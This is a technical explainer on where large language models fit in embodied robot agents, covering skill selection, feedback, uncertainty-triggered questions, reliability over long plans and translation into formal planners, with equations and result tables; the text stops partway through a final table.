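# Where large language models are used in embodied agents: planning, perception, code, objectives and direct action

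## The parts of an embodied agent and the places a language model can take

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated character that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Both kinds of model were developed outside robotics, but since 2022 engineers have used them at several points between a person's instruction and a robot's movement. The model's output can be a plan in plain English or a row of numbers for the motors, depending on where it is used.

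The example throughout is the instruction "put the mug in the sink". A person carries it out without noticing its parts, but in a robot, some part of the system must determine which object "mug" refers to, what to do first, where the hand should go, and which joints should turn to get it there.

### Once round the loop

The body is most often an arm made of rigid links connected by powered joints. The arm ends in a tool called an end effector, usually a two-finger gripper. A camera supplies images, and encoders in the joints measure the arm's position.

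The image, encoder readings and instruction arrive together, and some component then has to interpret the scene by finding the pixels that belong to the mug, its handle and the sink, and converting them into positions in metres. Roboticists use the word "grounding" for connecting words to the objects, places and abilities that are actually present. Interpreting the scene can fail for reasons unrelated to language. Depth cameras measure transparent surfaces poorly, for instance, so a glass mug may have no reliable position. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes ClearGrasp, a system that reconstructs the missing depth and raised a two-finger gripper's success on transparent objects from 12% to 72%.

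Once the robot has located the mug, something has to choose the next step. Many robots have skills, which are ready-made behaviours such as "pick up the mug" that another component can call by name. Whether a skill makes sense depends on affordances, meaning what the robot can do with an object in the present situation. For example, the robot can grasp a mug within reach, but not one behind a closed cupboard door.

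The chosen step then has to become a motion, commonly a series of target poses for the end effector. A pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Motors turn joints, so software must calculate a set of joint angles that produces each pose, which is known as inverse kinematics. Sometimes no solution exists, for example because the mug is out of reach. An arm with seven joints can have infinitely many solutions because it has one more joint than a pose has numbers, which lets its elbow swing while the hand stays still.

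Last comes the controller, the fast conventional software that turns a target into motor commands. Gao and colleagues give a typical rule for the joint torques $u$:

$$u = K\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) + B\,(\dot q_{\text{des}} - \dot q) + f$$

Here $q$ is the vector of measured joint angles, $q_{\text{des}}$ is the vector of requested ones, and a dot marks a velocity. The term with $K$ acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target, the term with $B$ damps the motion, and $f$ compensates for gravity and friction. A large $K$ makes the arm track the target closely, but it also makes the arm press hard on the countertop if a small error puts the target a centimetre below the surface. A rule of this kind only tracks the target it is given, so it cannot correct a hand that is moving towards the wrong mug.

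The motors turn, the scene changes, and the camera takes another picture. A closed-loop robot checks the result before its next decision, while an open-loop robot carries out its plan without checking. The difference matters when the gripper misses the object, a case Gao and colleagues discuss. A closed gripper shows that the robot attempted a grasp, but not that it succeeded. An outdated position, a poor grip or late execution may have caused the miss. An open-loop robot would still move to the sink and open its empty gripper there.

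### Policies, and how robots acquire them

For decades engineers wrote each of these parts by hand. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, list the weaknesses of that approach: errors accumulate from one module to the next, and simplified physical models break down in places less orderly than a factory line. The alternative is to learn a policy, which is whatever maps observations, and usually an instruction, to the next action. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

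$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

At time $t$, the policy receives the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's joint state $q_t$. It outputs an action chunk $A_t$, a short sequence of $H$ future actions predicted at once.

In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly. The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the movement of every joint. Fifty demonstrations can be enough for a small policy that does one thing, according to Cadene and colleagues, though it needs retraining whenever the conditions change. Imitation is also known to compound errors, because a small mistake puts the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, which makes the policy's next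 output worse.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with trial and error. After each action the robot receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores what happened, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. If the only reward is one point for a mug resting in the sink, the value should already be higher with the mug in the gripper than with the mug on the table, so the learner can measure progress long before it receives the point. But random motion almost never puts a mug in a sink, and hand-written rewards for partial progress are brittle. Reinforcement learning can still reach near-perfect success on some hard manipulation tasks after one to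 two hours of practice on a real robot, when a learned success detector provides the reward and a person steps in to correct mistakes.

### Robots and language before 2022

Most industrial robots needed no language. A trained worker moved the arm through each step of its task with a teach pendant, a portable control device, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. Early research systems were not much more flexible. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes them as dependent on rigid preprogrammed rules.

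By 2021 learned systems could take a sentence as input. CLIPort combined CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with a second network for spatial precision. CLIP's features helped identify what to handle, the second network helped determine where, and the system output one location for picking up and one for putting down. That format works well for moving a mug that is beside a sink, but not for taking one out of a closed cupboard, which requires opening the door first.

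In 2022, SayCan used a large language model for this missing layer. The model converted an instruction into a sequence of skills, and value functions checked whether the robot could carry them out in its current situation (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied AI*).

### Why builders turned to language models

The main reason is a shortage of robot data. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large VLM. The largest robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year of data.

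That second figure is already out of date. Kadam and Parsa list a 2026 model with about 20,000 hours of robot data, or over two years of continuous recording, and IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours, or over eleven years, within a year. With Scale AI's total, the ratio on Goldberg's measure would fall from 100,000 to a little under 9,000. The gap is also large when measured in tokens, the units in which models process data. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings pooled from 21 institutions, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text.

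Money alone will not quickly close the gap between web data and robot data. Model builders could collect web pages that people had already written for their own purposes, but records of a robot's observations, commands, contacts and failures do not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out. Each hour of data takes hardware and usually a human operator, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) adds that the operators' recordings often contain hesitations and outright failures.

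The substitutes also have problems. Goldberg argues that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds some 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but it contains no motor commands, and recovering precise three-dimensional motion from two-dimensional video remains very hard. Goldberg proposes putting robots to paid work with the help of conventional engineering and having them record data as they go. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years this way. However, that data comes from sorting packages, so it covers few of the skills a robot would need for other tasks, such as washing dishes.

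A language model can reduce the need for this data, because written text contains much of what the mug task requires: mugs have handles, dirty ones go in the sink, and full ones should stay upright. The weight of this particular mug, the friction of its glaze and the reach of this particular arm still have to come from robot data or engineering. Builders have tried different ways of combining that information with the language model's knowledge.

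### Five places for a language model

The table shows what a model might output for the example instruction in each place. The numbers and function names are invented.

| Place | Output for "put the mug in the sink" | What turns the output into movement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing steps | 1. Find the mug. 2. Pick up the mug. 3. Go to the sink. 4. Put down the mug. | A library of skills |
| Interpreting the scene | Mug handle at pixel (412, 305); sink at pixel (130, 220) | Depth measurement, a grasp planner and inverse kinematics |
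| Writing code | `mug = find("mug"); pick(mug); place(mug, find("sink"))` | The functions that the program calls |
| Supplying the objective | A cost: distance from mug to sink, plus a penalty for tilting | An optimiser that searches for the motion with the lowest cost |
| Producing actions | Hand 2 cm forward and 1 cm down, wrist turned 5°, gripper open | The controller, sometimes after inverse kinematics |

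The objective is the least intuitive of these, since it does not mention any movement. Written out, it could be

$$C = \lVert p_{\text{mug}} - p_{\text{sink}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\theta^2$$

where $p_{\text{mug}}$ and $p_{\text{sink}}$ are positions, $\theta$ is the mug's tilt away from upright, and $\lambda$ sets how much a spill matters compared with getting there. The optimiser tries out candidate motions in a model of the scene and keeps the cheapest. In reinforcement learning a reward plays the same part with the sign reversed.

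Two kinds of model produce the output in the last row. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is usually a VLM trained further on robot demonstrations so that it outputs actions. A general-purpose model without that training, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can also write the numbers as ordinary structured text. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct robot control and contrasts it with planning over skills and with writing code, both of which leave the execution to components that someone else has built.

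### How fast each part must answer

The places also differ in how long the robot can wait for the model's output. A model that lists four steps replies once, and perhaps again after each step if the robot checks its progress. A model that outputs small hand movements has to produce a new movement, or a new chunk of them, many times before the mug leaves the counter. The control rate, measured in hertz (Hz), is the number of new commands a component issues per second.

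At the lowest level of control, Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* specifies 1,000 Hz for the company's research arm, which means a new command and new measurements every millisecond. Learned policies run more slowly. Kadam and Parsa give 1 to 3 Hz for the largest version of RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the term VLA, and up to 50 Hz for π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence. Delays for general-purpose models are better measured in seconds. Across 74 matched tasks, Du and colleagues measured the time from the latest observation to the start of the next action. The median was 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.11 seconds for π0.5, the successor to π0.

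These delays matter if a kitchen robot's arm keeps moving while it waits for a reply. OSHA (1987) cites a recommended maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second for an arm during programming, which is deliberately slow. At that speed, if a model takes two seconds to reply, the hand travels 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 metres, far enough to pass the mug and hit whatever is behind it. At 3 metres per second, the top hand speed in Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, two seconds of motion would cover 6 metres, several times the length of the arm.

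| Source of the next command | Interval | Travel at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Motor loop of a research arm | 0.001 s | 0.25 mm |
| π0 at its top control rate | 0.02 s | 5 mm |
| π0.5, median decision | 0.11 s | 2.8 cm |
| RT-2, largest version | 0.33 to 1 s | 8 to 25 cm |
| A model that replies in two seconds | 2 s | 50 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra, median decision | 31.9 s | 8 m |

These figures come from different hardware and do not all measure the same thing, so only their orders of magnitude are useful to compare. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, so it can compute fewer than 14 chunks a second. It reaches 50 commands a second only because each chunk contains many commands.

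Chunks have a cost, which Gao and colleagues express as the age of an observation. If the first action in a chunk starts $A_0$ seconds after the camera took its picture, and actions follow at intervals of $\Delta t$, then action number $j$, counting from zero, relies on a picture of age

$$A_j = A_0 + j\,\Delta t$$

At 50 Hz, action 25 uses information half a second older than action 0 did. If someone has moved the mug in the meantime, the hand still goes to where the mug was.

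The usual remedy is to stack slow components on fast ones. One system in Gao and colleagues' survey could rotate two balls in a robot hand with a planner that ran at only 10 Hz, because a position controller underneath it ran at 1,000 Hz. This works as long as each decision from the slow layer stays roughly right until the next one arrives.

A robot that waits half a minute for each decision stands still most of the time. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.82 minutes per episode on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, roughly nine times as long as trained policies. Such delays are tolerable when a robot is handling a mug on a counter, but not when it has to keep its balance. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had the model direct 30 seconds of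 simulated locomotion. The run took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours, and the simulator had to pause the physics during each call.

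## Planning by choosing from a list of skills

Builders first tried language models as choosers of steps, the place where slow replies do the least harm.

### From plausible text to permitted actions

The simplest approach is to ask a model for a plan and see whether a body can carry it out. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, did this in VirtualHome, a simulated household whose characters can perform 42 basic actions, such as "walk", "open" and "grab". Combining those actions with the objects they apply to gives 47,522 permitted steps. The researchers gave each model one worked example and the name of a new task, then let it continue the text.

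Ten people judged whether the steps in each plan would complete the task, and the simulator determined whether a character could execute them. To be executable, steps had to use permitted wording and follow a workable order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. The judges accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 70% of the plans that people had written in VirtualHome's restricted format. But only 8% of the GPT-3 plans were executable. Wording alone could make a plan fail. For example, VirtualHome recognises neither the action nor the object in "microwave the chocolate milk". Some smaller models scored higher on executability, mostly because they copied the worked example, which was executable but was for a different task.

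To close the gap, the researchers added a second language model that converts a phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The planner generates several candidate phrases $\hat a$ for the next step, and the software picks the permitted action $a$ with the highest score:

$$\max_{\hat a}\left[\cos\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta\,P(\hat a)\right]$$

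Here $f$ maps a phrase to its vector, $P(\hat a)$ is the planner's average log-probability for the phrase, and $\beta$ is the weight on that log-probability. The permitted action then replaces the original phrase in the prompt, so the planner generates later steps from an action the character can perform.

This, together with a worked example chosen for its similarity to the new task, raised the executability of GPT-3's plans to 73%, but the judges' approval fell to 66%. Some phrases, like "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", packed several actions into one step and had no good match, and some plans stopped early because VirtualHome lacked the necessary action. A more basic problem is that the model received no description of the room, so it would write the same plan whether a mug was on the table, in the dishwasher or already in the character's hand.

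### SayCan: what is useful times what is possible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought the robot's situation into the choice with SayCan. Instead of writing freely, the model scores every entry in a fixed list of skills, each of which comes with a short description $\ell_\pi$, a policy that performs it and a value function. Given an instruction $i$, the steps $h$ chosen so far and the current state $s$, SayCan selects

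$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, h)$$

The first factor is the probability that the skill will succeed (the event $c_\pi$) if it starts now. SayCan gets this from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success, so the value function also measures affordance. The second factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next words of the plan. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability that the language model gave it.

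Suppose the instruction is "put the mug in the sink" and the mug is on a table across the room. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the sink | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

The skill that the language model scores highest would make the robot try to grasp a mug that is out of reach. SayCan instead selects "find the mug", which has the highest product of the two scores. The robot drives to the table, SayCan adds "find the mug" to the plan, and the scoring starts again. With the mug in reach, "pick up the mug" might score 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and be chosen. "Go to the sink" and "put down the mug" follow in the same way, until the highest-scoring entry is "done".

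Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a wheeled robot with one arm, using 101 instructions, 15 objects and five locations. The language model was Google's PaLM. Three people rated each plan and each execution, and two had to agree for it to count as a success.

| Version | Correct plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan in a mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan in a real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
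| Value functions removed | 67% | not reported |
| Free text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |
| PaLM replaced by FLAN, another language model | 70% | 61% |

Removing SayCan's affordance term lowered planning accuracy by 17 percentage points. The loss was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as "put the coke on the counter" given when the task was already partly done. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly with the affordance term and 2 without it. The sample is small, but a planner with no information about the scene should do worst on instructions like these.

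The move to the real kitchen barely affected planning, but execution fell by 14 points because the skills the robot had learned in the mock kitchen transferred poorly. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. On long tasks the model often stopped early, for example after bringing one of two requested objects. It also had trouble with negation ("a snack that isn't an apple"), but did better when it wrote a short explanation before scoring the skills.

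### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan adds each chosen skill to the plan whether or not the skill worked. If the robot fails to pick up a mug, it can still drive to the sink with an empty gripper, as an open-loop robot would. This can happen because the plan's text implies that the robot is holding the mug, and the value function for "go to the sink" is just as high without it.

*Inner Monologue*, by Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), added the missing information to the prompt. After each skill, a success detector adds a line of text saying whether the skill worked, and an object recogniser can add a list of visible objects. The planner can then choose "pick up the mug" again if the first attempt fails. In trials with a real arm that stacked blocks and sorted groceries, the researchers added a few millimetres of random error to the movements. An open-loop planner, which received no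 feedback, succeeded in 20% of runs. Success reports alone raised this to 40%, object lists alone to 45%, and both together to 90%. The two helped with different failures, since success reports prompted retries and object lists revealed things that had been hidden at the start.

The same group repeated SayCan's kitchen tasks, deliberately making skills fail in some trials. Over 120 evaluations, overall success rose from 31% for SayCan to 60% with both kinds of feedback. On disturbed tasks that combined driving and handling objects, it rose from 0% to 75%. But people supplied the object descriptions in the kitchen, so these results show how much feedback can help when perception is nearly perfect. A false report of success lets the robot carry on without the mug, and a false report of failure makes it repeat a finished step. Huang and colleagues also found that the planner sometimes ignored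 the reports and proposed skills for objects that weren't there.

In *LLM-Planner*, Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) objected to SayCan's scoring of actions. SayCan needs a list of every possible action and object pair in advance, which a robot entering an unfamiliar house doesn't have, and it has to score the whole list at every step. LLM-Planner has GPT-3 write a sequence of subgoals directly. If a subgoal fails or takes too long, the model gets a new prompt with the completed subgoals and the objects seen so far, and rewrites the rest of the plan. In one case the agent couldn't find a cup but had seen a cabinet, and the new plan sent it to look there.

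The researchers tested this on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, using 100 of its 21,023 training examples. Given only the goal, LLM-Planner completed 13% of the tasks in unfamiliar environments. HLSM, an earlier system trained on all the examples, completed 20%, but when Song and colleagues retrained its planner on the same 100 examples, HLSM completed fewer than 1%, even with step-by-step instructions. The reduced need for training data is therefore much clearer than the benefit of replanning, which added only 1.8 points. In ALFRED's unfamiliar validation rooms, LLM-Planner completed 15% of the tasks with 7 model calls per task, while a version of SayCan completed 10% with 22 calls, although SayCan had been given all the objects in advance. Between 47% and 68% of LLM-Planner's plans in those rooms were correct, so most of the correct plans may have failed because of the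 software that navigated and handled objects.

### Asking which mug

Feedback about the scene won't resolve an ambiguous instruction. If a robot is told to fetch the mug and there are two on the counter, it has to guess or ask, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor basis for choosing between them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for making that choice with a statistical guarantee.

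KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. This avoids a weakness of scoring whole descriptions, where a longer description tends to get a lower probability because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one.

The threshold for asking comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning arbitrary confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. The researchers collect $N$ example scenarios with known correct answers and compute $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f_i$ for each, where $\hat f_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. They sort these scores and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate they will tolerate. Call it $\hat q$. In a new scenario $x$, the robot keeps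 every option that clears the bar:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If only one option remains, the robot acts on it; otherwise it asks. In a made-up example, suppose $\hat q = 0.7$ and the model gives 0.48 to the blue mug, 0.40 to the white one and little to anything else. Both scores exceed $1 - \hat q = 0.3$, so the robot asks which mug the person means. If the model gave the blue mug 0.90, the robot would pick it up without asking.

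If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, the set contains the correct option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For plans with several steps, KnowNo scores the sequence by its least confident step, which extends the guarantee to the full plan. The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, since a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but it asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

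On a real kitchen robot with PaLM 2, KnowNo chose correctly in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%, compared with 62% and 51% without human help. The gap between choosing and completing is not covered by the guarantee, which assumes that the text describes every relevant object, that the skills work and that the person answers correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantee's statistical assumption is less plausible when a robot makes a sequence of decisions. A robot that asks a question in two out of three trials is also of limited use. To reduce the number of questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets while preserving the guarantee.

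### How reliability compounds over ten steps

Even a correct, unambiguous plan can be unlikely to succeed if it's long. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the robot may retry a failed step up to $r$ times. A plan of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^{r+1}\right]^n$$

For ten steps, this gives:

| Success per attempt | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
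|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each skill succeeds 90% of the time, allowing one retry per step has the same effect as raising every skill's reliability to 99%, which would usually be far harder. This assumes that the robot notices every failure. If it notices only a fraction $d$ of them, a step with one retry succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)\,d\,p$, where $p$ is the skill's success rate. With $p = 0.9$ and $d = 0.8$, that is 0.972, and ten such steps all succeed 75% of the time, compared with 90% if the robot notices every failure.

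It is also optimistic to assume that attempts are independent, because a mug that was too slippery to grip is probably still slippery. In *ActOR*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose among five skills (observe, explore, navigate, pick and place) for a humanoid robot that clears up operating rooms after surgery. In simulation, the system completed 83% of 60 trials when the planner could retry or change the plan, and 47% when the trial ended at the first reported failure. When the researchers introduced deliberate disturbances, the figures were 52% and 8%. Recovery depended on the kind of failure. The planner recovered in 15 of 24 trials where the robot had stopped short of its target, but in only 5 of 18 where the researchers had misaligned the first grasp, even though they removed the misalignment for the second attempt.

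### How often should the planner think again?

Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, tested whether it is best to replan after every step. They used four tabletop tasks in which a robot with two skills, pick and place, had to put objects in a basket or on a plate under rules such as "the red box must go in before the grey one". The hardest task was to make a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick from 50 starting arrangements of each task, giving 12 combinations of model and task. Newer models have since replaced all three.

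In all 12 combinations tested, a planner that replanned only when an action failed got every object into place in a larger share of trials than an open-loop planner did. The average gain was 21.7 percentage points. Nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it, so the gain came from correcting the models' own mistakes, mostly badly chosen coordinates. Replanning did little to correct mistakes about the rules, because breaking a rule doesn't make an action fail and so didn't trigger replanning. On one sorting task, GPT-4.1-mini got every object into place in 96% of trials but did so while obeying all the ordering rules in only 9%.

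The researchers then varied how often the planner replanned. Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those advantages were statistically significant. For Llama on the simplest task, frequent replanning cut the completion rate from 80% to 31%. Each new plan can fix an error or introduce one, so the argument about compounding errors applies to the planner's replies as well as the robot's movements.

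Showing the model its previous plan, with a note of which actions had worked, made a larger difference. This improved completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2 points on average. Without it, Llama's completion rate on the simplest task fell from 31% to zero. But the models were less likely to correct a faulty plan when it was in the prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend replanning often enough to react to changes and keeping the old plan in the prompt.

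### Why builders liked the list, and where it ends

The planners in these systems, PaLM and GPT-3, needed no robot data or fine-tuning, only a few examples in the prompt. The expensive robot training went into short skills that many tasks could share. A person can also read the plan before the robot moves and, with SayCan, see how each alternative scored.

The parts are easy to replace too. Swapping FLAN for PaLM raised SayCan's task completion rate from 61% to 74% with the same robot and skills. To add drawer tasks, Ahn and colleagues added the new skills and their value functions, and put an example in the prompt. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only 33% of them, because the drawer skills kept failing. A better planner can't fix a failing skill. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, where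 they distinguish the arrangement of existing abilities from the motor competence those abilities require.

Current systems keep the list and add more checks around it. *ADM-Planner* (2026) uses conventional software to reject plans with unknown skills, missing arguments or unsuitable objects, and it commits to one skill at a time and checks the result before continuing. *FRAMES* (2026) assigns monitoring and recovery to separate agents. Checking whether an action worked is still not standard. Of the 105 papers on language in embodied agents that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 30 reported using feedback from an outcome to change a later attempt.

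Checks can't supply a skill that is missing from the list. If the mug is in a closed dishwasher and the robot has no skill for opening one, the planner can describe the right step but has no skill to carry it out. Gao and colleagues still list this as a limit of skill selection in 2026. Later designs ease this limit by sending the planner's commands to a learned action model, which can attempt instructions that aren't registered as separate skills.

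Text also leaves out geometry. "Put down the mug" reads the same whether the sink is empty or piled with plates. Wang and colleagues had to put object coordinates in their prompts because the models couldn't work them out reliably from images. In ActOR's physical trials, a separate vision model located the objects. The humanoid disposed of a bottle in 14 of 20 attempts, and five of the six failures came from missing or misidentifying the bottle.

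Even with accurate positions, choosing one skill at a time can fail when an early movement constrains a later one. *Text2Motion* (2023) gives the example of picking up a hook to pull a box closer. Many grasps will lift the hook, but only some leave it usable for pulling, and a SayCan-style value function for "pick up the hook" is not trained to favor those grasps. Text2Motion instead searches for grasp positions and other parameters that give the whole sequence the best chance of success. For the mug, the easiest grasp might be from above, over the rim, but that grasp becomes a problem when the robot has to lower its hand under the tap.

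## Translating instructions into problems for a conventional planner

SayCan selects each skill before evaluating options for the next. Conventional planning software instead searches through whole sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal, and robots used it for decades before language models existed. The problem has to be written in a formal language rather than English, and in 2023 several groups used a language model to write it.

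### The mug as a planning problem

The usual formal language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides a problem into two files. The domain file contains the rules of the world, including each action's preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts it changes). An expert writes this file once for a given kind of task. Here is one action for a kitchen robot:

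```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?o - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (at ?o ?p)
                     (open ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?o) (not (at ?o ?p))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Names with question marks are variables, so this rule covers picking up any item from any place. The problem file describes one particular situation by listing the objects, the initial state and the goal:

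```
(:objects mug - item  dishwasher sink - place)
(:init (robot-at sink) (at mug dishwasher)
       (open sink) (hand-empty))
(:goal (at mug sink))
```

Planners normally treat any fact missing from the initial state as false, so the dishwasher here is closed. Suppose the domain file also defines "go", "open" and "put-down". The planner treats a state $s$ as a set of true facts. It can apply an action $a$ if $s$ contains all the action's preconditions, and the next state is

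$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ and $\text{add}(a)$ are the facts that the action makes false and true. Starting from the initial state, the planner explores the states it can reach until one contains the goal. For the mug it returns five steps: go to the dishwasher, open it, pick up the mug, go to the sink, put down the mug. The instruction never mentioned opening anything. The planner added that step because "pick-up" requires an open place.

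Most such planners are sound and complete, meaning their plans are logically correct and, given enough time, they find a plan if one exists. This guarantee applies only to the world the two files describe.

### LLM+P: the same model as translator and as planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the problem file. The prompt contained an English description of the situation and goal, plus one worked example from the same domain. The Fast Downward planner then took this file and a human-written domain file and searched for a plan for up to 200 seconds. GPT-4 translated the resulting plan back into English.

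The researchers compared this with asking GPT-4 for the plan directly, using 20 problems in each of seven domains. The table counts any correct plan, even one longer than necessary.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly, with an example | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
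| Storing crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 problems and GPT-4 alone solved 24. GPT-4's own plans mostly failed because they ignored preconditions. For example, they had the bartending robot reuse shot glasses without cleaning them. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-tile problems, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner could not find a plan that reached the goal.

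Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 included a made-up fact, `(empty)`, and left out that the bottom block was on the table.

A planner can also minimise cost. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and came back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. In the planner's plan, the robot put the bottle down beside the can, threw the can away and picked the bottle up again, at a travel cost of 22.

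### Adding time and geometry

A valid PDDL plan can include "pick up the mug" even if the arm can't reach the mug. Task and motion planning (TAMP) searches for the actions and movements together, so it can reject a grasp over the rim that would cause problems under the tap and try the handle instead. But the search slows sharply as the number of objects and steps grows, and the planner still needs a formal goal.

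*Guiding Long-Horizon Task and Motion Planning with Vision Language Models* (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) presents VLM-TAMP, in which a VLM breaks the goal into subgoals, such as having the chicken in the pot, and a task and motion planner works out the actions and motions for each. If the lid is in the way, the planner adds a step to remove it. If the planner can't reach a subgoal, the VLM gets a list of the objects the robot collided with and proposes new subgoals.

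The system was tested in simulated kitchens, where making chicken soup took 30 to 50 actions. With GPT-4o mini as the VLM, it succeeded in 50% to 100% of trials, depending on the kitchen and the number of arms. When the same model proposed actions instead of subgoals, and the planner could add only movements of the robot's base, no trial succeeded. Giving the VLM a second or third attempt helped with subgoals but not with actions. Subgoals probably worked better because they let the planner add steps the VLM had omitted.

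These results have two limits. The planner had a perfect 3D model of the kitchen, and "success" meant that it found collision-free motions for every subgoal the VLM had proposed, so a plan could count as a success even if the VLM had left out a necessary step, such as adding salt.

Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, translated instructions into Signal Temporal Logic, which can express deadlines and prohibitions. For a robot that must get to the kitchen within 60 seconds and stay out of a freshly mopped hallway, the translation might be

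$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{enter(kitchen)} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,\text{not\_enter(hallway)}$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in the interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout the interval". A planner then computes a path with a time for each waypoint. AutoTAMP checks the formula's syntax with simple rules. To check its meaning, the system shows the language model the planned sequence of rooms and times and asks whether it fits the original instruction.

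The results for GPT-4 on three simulated navigation tasks show when translation is worth the trouble:

| Task | GPT-4 plans, with feedback | GPT-4 translates, no checks | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
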